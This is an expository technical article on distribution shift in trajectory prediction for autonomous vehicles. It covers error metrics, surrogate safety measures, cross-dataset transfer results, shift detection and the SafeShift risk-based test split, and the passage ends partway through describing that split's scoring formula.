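# Distribution shift in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles: building safety-informed test distributions

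## What trajectory predictors do and how their errors are scored

A trajectory predictor takes the recent motion of road users, usually together with a map, and outputs the paths they are likely to follow over the next few seconds. In an autonomous vehicle, it sits between perception, which locates and tracks nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own motion. Most current predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Their errors tend to grow when the traffic they meet differs from their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Dangerous situations are a particular worry because they are rare in recordings, so a predictor can have a low average error and still do badly in the few scenes where a wrong prediction leads to a crash. Several research groups have therefore built test sets from the riskier scenes in existing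 recordings.

### One scene at a junction

An autonomous vehicle, the ego vehicle, is approaching a junction at 10 m/s (36 km/h). An oncoming car 40 m away is slowing down, and a cyclist is riding along the right-hand kerb. The predictor receives the positions, speeds and headings of both road users over the last second or more, along with lane centre lines, crossings and stop signs. It outputs a set of possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. For the oncoming car, it might assign 0.6 to going straight on, 0.3 to turning left across the ego vehicle's lane in front of it, and 0.1 to turning left after the ego vehicle has passed. The planner then searches for a motion that is safe enough against all of these paths, perhaps slowing down until it is clear whether the car will turn.

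*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as estimating a probability distribution over future states given the observations of the last few seconds. The predictor estimates $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is everything it receives and $y$ is the future that follows. Only one future happens, so a recording contains a single $y$ for each $x$.

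Most tests are open-loop, meaning that they compare predictions with a fixed recording, so the ego vehicle's response to those predictions cannot affect the outcome. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on its predictions in a simulator and other road users can respond. Wang and colleagues object that open-loop benchmarks usually assume flawless perception, and that more accurate predictions do not necessarily improve the driving of the whole system.

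### The recordings

Research in this field often uses three datasets. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, 574 hours in all. Researchers use it in overlapping windows of about nine seconds, with one second of history and eight of future. The prediction-model paper *MotionLM* (2023) reports 1.1 million such windows. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes of 11 seconds from six cities, each split into five seconds of history and six of future, according to *JointMotion* (2024), a paper on another prediction method. The third dataset, nuScenes, is much smaller, with 5.5 hours from Boston and Singapore, and uses two seconds of history and six of future. Because errors grow with time, a score at eight seconds on Waymo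 data is not directly comparable to a score at six seconds on Argoverse 2, even when the metric has the same name.

### Distance errors and the best of several guesses

The usual score is a displacement error, a distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions. Write $y_t$ for the recorded position of a road user at future time step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

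$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert_2 .$$

A prediction that drifts steadily from the true path until it is 6 m off at the end has an FDE of 6 m and an ADE of about 3 m. When a predictor outputs $K$ paths, researchers usually score only the closest one:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_t - y_t\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_T - y_T\rVert_2 .$$

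$K$ is often six, the number used in Waymo's benchmark. If a model predicts several road users jointly, the minimum is taken over whole combinations of paths, so a single combination has to fit every road user.

Taking the minimum rewards a model for covering several possible outcomes. Suppose the oncoming car at the junction is equally likely to turn or to go straight. A model with a single guess can lower its expected squared error by predicting a path between the two, which no driver would take. With several guesses, it can predict both paths, and the best-of-K error counts only the guess closest to what the car does.

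However, picking the closest path requires the recorded future, which the ego vehicle does not have on the road. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 10 m stretch, and the predictor has no information about where. A single guess in the middle is off by 2.5 m on average. With six guesses spaced 2 m apart from one end of the stretch to the other, the nearest is off by 0.5 m on average. This fivefold reduction in error gives the planner no new information about where the car will end up.

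Ettinger and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. The minADE of their recurrent network kept improving, "artificially" in their word, as they let it make more predictions. This effect also makes some published differences in error hard to interpret. Their best network had an average error of 1.34 m on vehicles over eight seconds, compared with 11.0 m for their constant-velocity baseline, which assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. But the network made six predictions and the baseline made one.

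Other scores are meant to repair this, or to make the result less sensitive to a few very large errors. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths comes within a set distance of the recorded one, and that distance varies between benchmarks. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework for running the same predictors on several datasets, counts a miss when minFDE exceeds 2 m. Ettinger and colleagues allow errors at eight seconds of up to 6 m along the direction of travel and 3 m sideways for road users moving at 11 m/s or more, and half that for those below 1.4 m/s. If a fast car ends up in the predicted lane but 5 m further along than predicted, the prediction is therefore a miss under the *UniTraj* rule but not under Ettinger and colleagues' rule.

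Brier-FDE (also brier-minFDE) brings in the probabilities. It adds a penalty to the best-of-K error,

$$\text{Brier-FDE} = \mathrm{minFDE}_K + (1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the closest path. The uninformed predictor with six evenly spaced guesses gives each a probability of 1/6, so its 0.5 m becomes 1.19. A predictor with the same 0.5 m error that had put 0.9 on the right path scores 0.51. The penalty can never exceed 1, though, and where errors run to many metres it hardly registers.

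Mean average precision, or mAP, comes from object detection. A predicted path is a true positive if it matches the recorded one by the miss-rate rule. Each road user can have only one true positive, and any other confident paths are false positives. Varying the confidence threshold for including a path traces a curve of precision (the share of included paths that match) against recall (the share of road users who have a match). Average precision is the area under that curve. Ettinger and colleagues compute it separately for eight shapes of movement, including left turns, U-turns and standing still, then take the mean so that common straight driving does not outweigh rare U-turns. In the experiment in which minADE kept falling, mAP peaked at three predictions for the three- and five-second horizons and at six for the eight-second horizon.

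### Two ways of counting predicted collisions

None of these scores accounts for whether a predicted path runs through another car. Predicted collision rates are meant to measure this, and the two that matter most for tests on risky scenes are defined differently.

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) counts how many other road users each predicted path collides with when those others follow their recorded paths, then averages this count over all predicted paths. Repeated contact with the same road user counts once. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path.

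A predictor that outputs six paths for one road user in each of ten scenes produces sixty paths. If one of them runs through two parked cars and the rest hit nothing, the per-path collision rate is two collisions in sixty paths, or 0.033, and the per-scenario rate is one scene in ten, or 0.10. If the other five paths in that scene each hit one parked car as well, the per-path rate rises to 0.117 and the per-scenario rate stays at 0.10. Two predictors can therefore rank differently under the two rates, and no fixed factor converts one rate to the other.

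The test for contact may differ too. If the 0.25 m threshold in *ControlledShifts* is measured between centre points, as the definition suggests, two cars 1.8 m wide travelling side by side would have to overlap by most of their width before the scene counted as contact. Ettinger and colleagues instead took only the most probable path and checked whether the outlines of the two road users overlap. By that test, 27.9% of the vehicles in their standard validation scenes collided with something when a simple recurrent network predicted their paths, and 38.4% when the constant-velocity baseline did.

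The newer figures look reassuringly small next to those percentages. Stoler and colleagues and Navarro and colleagues both tested MTR, a transformer-based predictor, on randomly divided Waymo data. They report 0.062 and 0.054 respectively, but in different units, so the similarity is coincidental. The two groups also used different subsets of the data and different versions of the network.

None of these numbers can be read as a crash rate. In the SafeShift experiment, even the recorded tracks of real road users score 0.008 on the random split. Taken literally, with eight-second paths, that would be one collision for every 17 minutes a road user spends in traffic. Most of these contacts presumably come from tracking noise or from how the count handles vehicle size.

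### Why equal errors can differ in danger

In the recording of the cyclist by the kerb, the ego vehicle passes with an uncomfortably small gap of 0.6 m. Throughout the manoeuvre, one predictor places the cyclist 1 m to the right of the true path, away from the ego vehicle, and another places the cyclist 1 m to the left, towards it. Both predictors have an ADE and an FDE of 1 m.

Now suppose the planner slows down or moves over whenever the predicted clearance is less than 1 m. With the first prediction, it computes a clearance of 1.6 m and drives past the cyclist at full speed, with an actual clearance of 0.6 m. With the second, it computes an overlap of 0.4 m and brakes. The second error is much safer for the cyclist, although it delays the car, and an unnecessary hard stop is risky if another vehicle is following closely.

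A predicted collision rate does not solve this problem, because it gives the safer error the worse score. When collisions are judged by overlapping outlines, only the cautious prediction collides with the ego vehicle's recorded path. The rate measures how often a predictor has road users passing through one another, which is a fair sign that it has misjudged an interaction. Whether the vehicle would have crashed depends on the direction of the error, who was near enough to be hit, and what the planner did with the prediction.

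### Measuring how near a scene came to a crash

To find the scenes where errors matter most, researchers need a measure of danger that doesn't require a crash. Traffic engineers have long used surrogate safety measures for this. Stoler and colleagues use four of them, and *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers much the same four in a toolkit for several datasets.

Three apply when one vehicle follows another. Suppose, for example, that the follower drives at $v_f = 15$ m/s and the leader at $v_l = 10$ m/s, with a gap of $d = 20$ m.

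- Time to collision is the time until they touch if both keep their speed: $d/(v_f - v_l) = 20/5 = 4$ s. It has no finite value when the follower is not closing in.
- Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the place where the leader is now: $d/v_f = 20/15 \approx 1.3$ s. (Some definitions measure front bumper to front bumper, which adds the leader's length.)
- The deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC, is the constant braking with which the follower would just match the leader's speed before touching it: $(v_f - v_l)^2/(2d) = 25/40 \approx 0.6$ m/s², a gentle lift of the foot.

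If the leader is standing still, time to collision drops to 1.3 s and the required braking rises to 5.6 m/s², which is hard braking, while the headway stays at 1.3 s. If both vehicles drive at 15 m/s, they are not on course to collide and no braking is needed, but the headway is still 1.3 s. A short headway means the follower is exposed to whatever the leader does next, whereas time to collision and required braking describe a conflict already under way.

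When two road users' paths cross, the relevant measure is the difference between their times to reach the conflict point. A car 30 m from that point at 10 m/s arrives in 3.0 s, and a cyclist 12 m from it at 5 m/s arrives in 2.4 s. A difference of 0.6 s is a near miss at best, whereas with a difference of 5 s neither would have to pay much attention to the other. Stoler and colleagues combine measures like these with speed, acceleration and other features of motion into a single safety-relevance score for each scene.

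Kalman difficulty measures how hard a path is to predict. A Kalman filter estimates a road user's position and velocity from noisy observations, and in its linear form it predicts the path by extending the current motion. Feng and colleagues define Kalman difficulty as the final displacement error of that prediction. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops after 20 m. The filter predicts that the car will be 60 m down the road six seconds after braking begins, so the difficulty is 40 m. A car that holds its speed and lane scores close to zero.

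How hard a trajectory is to predict only partly matches how dangerous the situation is. A braking car can be hard to predict but pose little danger, for example when it stops at a red light on an empty street. Two cars that approach the same crossing at constant speed and miss each other by half a second are very easy to predict, even though they nearly collide.

### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift covers two changes that call for different remedies. One is a change in which scenes occur, $P(x)$. If a predictor is trained in a city of grid-shaped junctions and then used in one full of roundabouts, many of its inputs will be of a kind that was rare in training, even if drivers everywhere behave alike in the same situation. Training on more recordings of roundabouts, from anywhere, should help.

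The other is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of futures given the same history. For example, nine in ten drivers may stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in one town, but only three in ten in the next. The right prediction then differs between the towns even if the map, positions and speeds are identical. Training on more data from the first town will only make the predictor more confident in the wrong prediction for the second.

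*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses drone footage of a busy merging section in Nanjing to compare lane changes around crashed vehicles with ordinary ones at the same site. At least one driver in the target lane refused to let the other vehicle in during 79.4% of the lane changes around a crash, compared with 28.6% of those that the road layout forced and 21.7% of those that drivers chose freely. The kind of shift this creates for a predictor depends on its inputs. If it receives only tracks and a lane map, a slow car beside a gap looks much as it does in any congestion, so the outcome has changed for the same $x$. If its inputs also include the wreck in the road, the scene is a new kind of $x$, for which the predictor lacks training examples.

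Re-splits divide an existing dataset into new training and test scenes by some chosen property. They are mostly meant to change $P(x)$, since the cities, sensors and drivers stay the same, but they can also change $P(y \mid x)$ if the property depends on the recorded future. For example, if near misses are held out for testing, then of two scenes with the same history, the one that ends in a near miss goes to the test set and the other goes to training.

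### Why recordings hold few dangerous scenes

Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles usually drive straight at constant velocity, and Feng and colleagues found that straight paths make up 54% to 68% of trajectories in Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes. Easy paths, with a Kalman difficulty under 10 m, account for about 24% of trajectories in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

The Waymo figure is probably the lowest in large part because of how the scenes were selected. Ettinger and colleagues searched a collection orders of magnitude larger for merges, unprotected turns, hard acceleration and road users passing close to one another, so their dataset already has a much higher share of these events than ordinary traffic. Stoler and colleagues still judge most of its scenes to be benign, and speak of a "curse of rarity". Existing datasets also lack dense traffic, as Selzer and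 Flohr (2026) point out in *DeepUrban*, a set of drone recordings made mostly in German cities. Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users make up 95% of the road users in their recordings, against 10% in Waymo's by their count.

Actual crashes are even rarer. Chen and colleagues chose a site in Nanjing because it had so many crashes, and flew drones over it during the morning rush hour on working days for a year. They recorded 50 crashes in a little over 200 hours, or about one every four hours. At that rate, a dataset as long as nuScenes would contain one or two crashes. nuScenes itself should contain fewer, because it isn't limited to rush hours at a crash-prone site.

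People also prevent most of the crashes that might have happened. A driver who sees a child near the kerb slows down early, so the recording shows a car slowing down and a child on the pavement. Stoler and colleagues count such early reactions as safety-relevant, and to find them they start from the path the road user would have taken without reacting.

When dangerous scenes are rare, a predictor's average error can fall even as its error in those scenes rises. Suppose a predictor has an error of 1 m in 99% of scenes and 5 m in the 1% that are dangerous, for an average of 1.04 m. A new version reduces the error in ordinary scenes to 0.9 m but doubles it to 10 m in the dangerous ones. The average falls to 0.99 m, so the new version scores better on a leaderboard.

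## Tests on other datasets, cities and road types

A predictor's average error on familiar traffic also doesn't show how much the error grows on traffic from somewhere else. Researchers measure that growth by training a predictor on one set of recordings and testing it on another.

### Two early benchmarks

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) argued that existing driving benchmarks did not check whether a vehicle could recognise an unfamiliar scene or recover from one. It introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving tasks in scenes unlike the training data. CARNOVEL measures how well a driving system's uncertainty correlates with its infractions, how many manoeuvres it completes in novel scenes, and how efficiently it adapts when an expert corrects it. These measures test the ego vehicle's own driving and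 give little direct evidence about predictions of other road users.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) released recordings from the Russian company Yandex's self-driving cars for predicting vehicle motion. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used 388,406 of these scenes for training and 36,804 for testing. The test scenes include two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. Because the test set mixes new cities with new weather, researchers cannot tell from a higher overall error which of the two caused it. But they can divide the scenes again using the city and weather labels.

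### Three datasets and three predictors

Feng and colleagues tested transfer between nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo with three transformer-based predictors: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). They converted the datasets to one format with two seconds of history and six of future, spaced the map points evenly, and predicted only vehicles. They trained each predictor on each dataset and tested it on all three. MTR's Brier-FDE scores were as follows (lower is better).

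| MTR trained on | Training trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Comparing models within a column of such a table is usually fairer than comparing results along a row, because the test set stays fixed while the training differs. A row follows one model from its home dataset to the others, so it mixes the effect of transfer with differences in how hard the test sets are. On Waymo, the Argoverse 2 model's score is 2.2 times that of the Waymo-trained model, and the nuScenes model's is 3.5 times (higher is worse). The nuScenes model's miss rate is 71%, against 22% for the Waymo-trained model. But on nuScenes, the Waymo-trained model is only 8% worse than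 the home-trained one, which had very little training data.

For all three predictors, training on Waymo transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. To test whether dataset size explained this order, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoBot, using 30,000 random samples from each dataset. The order stayed the same. Averaged over the test sets from the other two datasets, the scores were 4.23 for Waymo training, 4.87 for Argoverse 2 and 5.68 for nuScenes (lower is better). They attributed Waymo's remaining advantage to its greater variety, including about twice as many turns. More data also helped, as AutoBot's score on Argoverse 2 improved from 4.04 with 30,000 Waymo samples to 3.23 with the full Waymo training set.

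A predictor's rank on the dataset it was trained on was a poor guide to its rank on other datasets. Of the three models trained on Waymo, AutoBot was the worst on Waymo, with 2.47 against 2.13 for MTR and 2.10 for Wayformer. It was the best on Argoverse 2, with 3.23 against 3.63 for MTR and 3.60 for Wayformer, but the worst again on nuScenes.

Predictions for pedestrians worsened less. AutoBot's Brier-FDE for pedestrians was 14% higher on Argoverse 2 when it was trained on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2, and 25% higher on Waymo when it was trained on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo.

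The common format does not remove differences in how each company collected and annotated its data. To avoid these, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on one city at a time from nuPlan, a dataset made for testing planners, with 10,000 samples from each city.

| AutoBot trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
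| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every model did best in its own city. The Singapore-trained model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues had expected because people drive on the left there. But driving side cannot be the whole explanation, because the Boston-trained model did worse in Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore. Street layout or the mix of manoeuvres in each city's sample might account for this result.

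Training on all three datasets together removed nearly all of the gap, as the last row of the first table shows. This is a hint about which kind of shift is at work. If the same history often led to different futures in different datasets, one model would have to compromise between them. MTR apparently did not have to, which suggests that much of the gap comes from unfamiliar scenes, the $P(x)$ kind of shift, and less from drivers who behave differently in the same situation. (It is also possible that the network picks up from map details or tracking noise which dataset a scene belongs to, and learns each one separately.)

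On nuScenes, the extra data cut MTR's score from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns. It helped little on the hardest paths, those with a Kalman difficulty of 50 to 100 m, where the score fell only from 4.25 to 4.20.

Training on the datasets one after another also worked less well than training on them together. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Waymo-trained AutoBot on Argoverse 2, its score there improved by 0.92, but its score on Waymo got worse by 0.52. Simulated traffic was a poor substitute for recorded traffic. An AutoBot trained on 30,000 simulated scenes scored 14.35 on nuScenes, compared with 3.55 for one trained on nuScenes.

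### Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) looked more closely at transfer between the two larger datasets. They gave every model five seconds of history and had it predict the next 4.1 seconds, because the Waymo recordings they used last 9.1 seconds. They dropped lane boundaries and junction labels, which Waymo provides only partly or not at all, and scored predictions for one road user per scene. The training sets contained about 472,000 scenes from Waymo and 200,000 from Argoverse 2.

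Two of the paper's predictors, QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million), represent a path as a sequence of points. The paper's own model, EP, has only 345,000 parameters and uses polynomials for both input and output. The path of a car with constant acceleration, for example, needs three coefficients per coordinate, however many time steps it covers. EP cannot reproduce every jitter in a track, which reduces its accuracy somewhat but should also keep it from learning one dataset's measurement noise.

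The models also differ in how they learn from the other road users in a scene. Forecast-MAE predicts a single path for each of them and gives errors in those paths less weight in training, whereas QCNet treats all road users the same. Yao and colleagues built EP both ways, as EP-F and EP-Q, and also trained versions of all three models that learn only from the scored road user.

EP was the least accurate on Argoverse 2, the dataset the models were trained on. With six guesses, EP-Q had a final error of 0.92 m, against 0.70 m for QCNet. But EP's error grew the least when the models were tested on Waymo, and EP-Q's average error with a single guess fell from 1.16 m to 1.14 m.

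Errors rose steeply when Yao and colleagues tested Waymo-trained models on Argoverse 2. The researchers had expected all models to generalise better after training on Waymo, the larger dataset. The table gives minFDE over six guesses, in metres. Each value in the middle column is the error on Waymo plus the reported increase.

| Predictor | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 |
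|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

EP-Q moved from second place to first, but it leads QCNet by less than 2 cm. Its lead in average error over the path is larger, at 0.61 m against 0.70 m. The comparison is not quite fair to QCNet, though, because the Waymo scenes did not fit into memory and Yao and colleagues had to limit QCNet's input to the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements. In this direction, learning from the other road users reduced EP-Q's increase in minADE from 0.31 m to 0.25 m but made no difference to QCNet.

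Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons why Waymo, the larger dataset, transfers worse, but leave the question open. The first is the length of the history. Both datasets favour road users who brake, turn or otherwise do something hard to predict. Waymo's own task starts after 1.1 seconds of history. If the history lasts five seconds instead, it may already include the braking or turning, and the rest of the path is easy to predict. In support, they show that Waymo paths stay closer to constant velocity after five seconds than after 1.1. A model trained on this easier task may then struggle on Argoverse 2. The second reason is that Waymo's tracks are cleaner, so the training data contains few tracks as noisy as those in Argoverse 2.

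Much of the surprise also depends on how the errors are compared. Yao and colleagues use the row reading, subtracting a model's error on the dataset it was trained on from its error on the other dataset. For EP-Q's average error with a single guess, their figures also allow the column reading, which compares models trained on different datasets on the same test data. On Waymo, the EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2, which had seemed to lose no accuracy there, has an error of 1.14 m, 39% higher than the 0.82 m of the EP-Q trained on Waymo. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained EP-Q has an error of 1.46 m, 26% higher than the 1.16 m of the one trained on Argoverse 2. By this measure Waymo data transfers better, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. This comparison is also flawed, because the training sets differ in size and the models trained on Argoverse 2 come from an earlier study with a different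 prediction horizon.

### Newer predictors, junctions and roundabouts

*RetroMotion* (2025) presents a predictor that forecasts each road user separately and then revises the forecasts of interacting pairs together. When trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, it missed the recorded end point by more than 2 m in 31% of cases, compared with 40% to 45% for the three predictors in Feng and colleagues' experiment. But its minFDE was 2.84 m, against 2.41 m for AutoBot, so it must have been further off when it did miss. On V2X-Seq, which combines recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, its miss rate was 21%, compared with 34% for Wayformer. These are fair results on unfamiliar data, but without a version trained on either target dataset, we can't tell how much accuracy it lost by switching datasets. The comparison with the older predictors is also inexact, because *RetroMotion* trained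 on Waymo's standard task with one second of history and they trained with two.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assesses the older predictors more favourably, describing the performance of Wayformer and MTR on unseen datasets as promising. In its tests, two methods trained to fill in hidden parts of scenes from a single dataset, including Forecast-MAE, transferred poorly. The paper suggests that they learn patterns specific to that dataset.

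Road type can change without a change of dataset. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, trained their predictor on either intersections or roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset. The intersection-trained model had a best-of-six final error of 1.41 m on intersections and 1.56 m on roundabouts. Lu and colleagues take this increase of about 10% as evidence that the model generalises. Yet the same predictor reached 1.08 m on roundabouts after training on roundabouts, so by the column reading, training on the wrong road type made the error 44% higher. The reverse transfer cost nothing, as the roundabout-trained model matched the intersection-trained one on intersections. A model trained on the whole dataset roughly halved the intersection-trained model's error on both. (Later work on held-out road layouts builds a benchmark around this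 kind of split.)

Lu and colleagues also trained their predictor on either INTERACTION or the first version of Argoverse and tested it on the other. They concluded that performance fell more when testing on Argoverse, the more diverse dataset, but the difference is tiny. Compared with training and testing on the same dataset, the final error rose by 0.28 m on Argoverse and 0.27 m on INTERACTION, and the percentage increase was larger on INTERACTION.

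### What else changes with the dataset

Wang and colleagues expect deployed vehicles to encounter unfamiliar road geometry, different traffic densities, shifting driving norms and new regulations. Training a model on one dataset and testing it on another can include all of these changes, but it also introduces changes unrelated to traffic.

The most obvious differences between datasets are in sensors and labelling. If one company's tracks wobble by 20 cm and another's by 5 cm, a predictor may predict a lane change because of the wobble, even though the cars are driving in the same way. Lu and colleagues make the same point about their own transfer, in which sensor noise and traffic conditions changed together. Maps differ too, and simplifying them to what the datasets have in common removes information that a deployed predictor would have.

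History length and prediction horizon have to match across datasets, and the choice can change the task, as it did with Waymo's five seconds. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) examines whether the distance between datasets in a learned representation predicts how well models transfer. It compares 24 datasets using a three-second horizon, the shortest among the datasets with official test sets. A car at 10 m/s covers 30 m in that time, so the test leaves out much of what makes an eight-second prediction hard.

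The datasets also differ in which road users they select for prediction. Argoverse 2 marks one per scene and Waymo up to eight, and each company used its own criteria for interesting behaviour. A gap in results between the two datasets may partly reflect those criteria.

Training on one city and testing on another within the same dataset, such as nuPlan, removes most differences in equipment and annotation, but road layout and driver behaviour still change together. Re-splitting a dataset avoids this by also keeping the cities the same.

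None of the transfer results in metres shows whether the larger errors lead to more predicted collisions. Feng and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report displacement errors, in some cases with miss rates. *RetroMotion* gives an overlap rate on Argoverse 2 only for an experiment in which the researchers instructed the model to make cars turn. For left turns, the model's paths overlapped another road user in 18% of cases, compared with 23% for the crude turns the researchers had fed in. This comparison measures how well the model corrects a bad instruction, rather than how often its ordinary forecasts on unfamiliar data overlap other road users.

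### Recognising a shift while driving

If a predictor does worse in some places, it would help to detect when the vehicle enters one. The detector has to work without the future path, since the vehicle cannot wait several seconds to check its prediction.

Filos and colleagues trained several copies of a model and compared how plausible each found the same path. In familiar scenes the copies should roughly agree, and a large variance between them is the warning. De Vita and colleagues need only one trained predictor. They keep its encoder, the part that turns a scene into an internal representation, and train a new decoder to predict the second half of the observed history from the first half. On the road the vehicle has already seen both halves, so it can compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ of this small forecast at once. The warning score is the length of the loss's gradient with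 respect to $h_L$, the input to the decoder's last layer:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2 .$$

Roughly, $S$ measures how much the internal representation would have to change to fit what the road user did. Calculating it takes three to four milliseconds and does not modify the original predictor.

De Vita and colleagues evaluate their score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. Their score reached 71.0% on the new cities and weather in the Shifts data, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier detector tested and 51% to 53% for versions of Filos and colleagues' method. This is a clear improvement, but the detector still ranks the familiar scene higher in 29% of pairs.

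De Vita and colleagues also removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data of the first Argoverse dataset and treated the removed paths as the shift. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast driving. However, the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes, and results varied more between runs. They attribute this to poor training after so much data was removed. Since the AUROC is still above 70%, they presumably reversed the score for this dataset, which a vehicle could not do without examples of the shift it is supposed to detect.

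The best results come from a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free episodes, then compared its scores one second before impact in 1,000 episodes that ended in a collision with its scores in 1,000 safe ones. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. A detector based on reconstructing the observed path reached only 64.3% at intersections. However, one second is a short warning. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 10 m in that time, and it needs all 10 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², which leaves no time to react. Half the test episodes also ended in a collision, a far higher share than in real driving, so the results understate the problem of false alarms. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a collision, a detector that catches 90% of collisions and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe episodes will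 raise about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one.

De Vita and colleagues do not report whether their score rises with the predictor's displacement error. Malinin and colleagues had argued that a warning signal should track error, because a predictor can handle some shifted scenes well and fail on rare scenes from its own training distribution. They proposed sorting predictions by uncertainty, replacing the most uncertain ones with the truth, and measuring how quickly the remaining error falls. One of De Vita and colleagues' own checks gives reason to doubt that their score tracks error. When they used the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ itself as the warning on the Shifts data, the AUROC was only 51%, so the decoder forecast the recent past about as well in new cities and bad weather as in familiar conditions. The gradient did differ between shifted and familiar scenes, but the shifted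 scenes were hardly more difficult to predict, at least on this short task.

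## Holding out the riskiest recorded scenes: the SafeShift experiment

In the SafeShift experiment, Stoler and colleagues re-split the Waymo data by risk instead of moving to another dataset. They gave each scene a safety-relevance score, trained two predictors on the lower-scoring scenes, and tested them on the 20% with the highest scores. For each predictor, they measured distance errors and counted predicted collisions. They released a first version of the paper in September 2023 and published it at a conference in June 2024.

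### From recorded tracks to one score per scene

The score starts with individual features, which describe one road user's motion and include speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), waiting time, the difference between speed and the lane's limit, and the share of time spent following a lane. Another feature, the anomaly value, is the distance between the road user's path and the nearest of a set of typical movements that Stoler and colleagues found by clustering.

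Social features describe pairs of road users. Four are familiar surrogate safety measures: time to collision, time headway, required braking and the difference in arrival times at a conflict point. The last has two versions, one for points where two paths meet and one for map locations such as crosswalks and stop signs. Stoler and colleagues also count moments when two road users' centre points or path segments overlap, and add an anomaly value for the pair.

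For some features, such as speed, a larger value already means more risk. For others, such as time to collision, a smaller value does, so the score uses the inverse: 4 s becomes 0.25 and 1 s becomes 1. Stoler and colleagues then take the highest value that each feature reaches at any time step and add up these maxima with fixed weights:

$$\mathrm{IndScore}^{(i)} = \sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{ind}}} w_v \max_t v_t^{(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{SocScore}^{(i,j)} = \sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{soc}}} w_v \max_t v_t^{(i,j)},$$

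$$\mathrm{TrajScore}^{(i)} = \mathrm{IndScore}^{(i)} + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{SocScore}^{(i,j)} .$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are road users, $v$ is a feature after any inversion, and $w_v$ is its weight. Because of the maximum, a near miss that lasts half a second counts as much as one that lasts five seconds. The maxima of different features can come from different moments.

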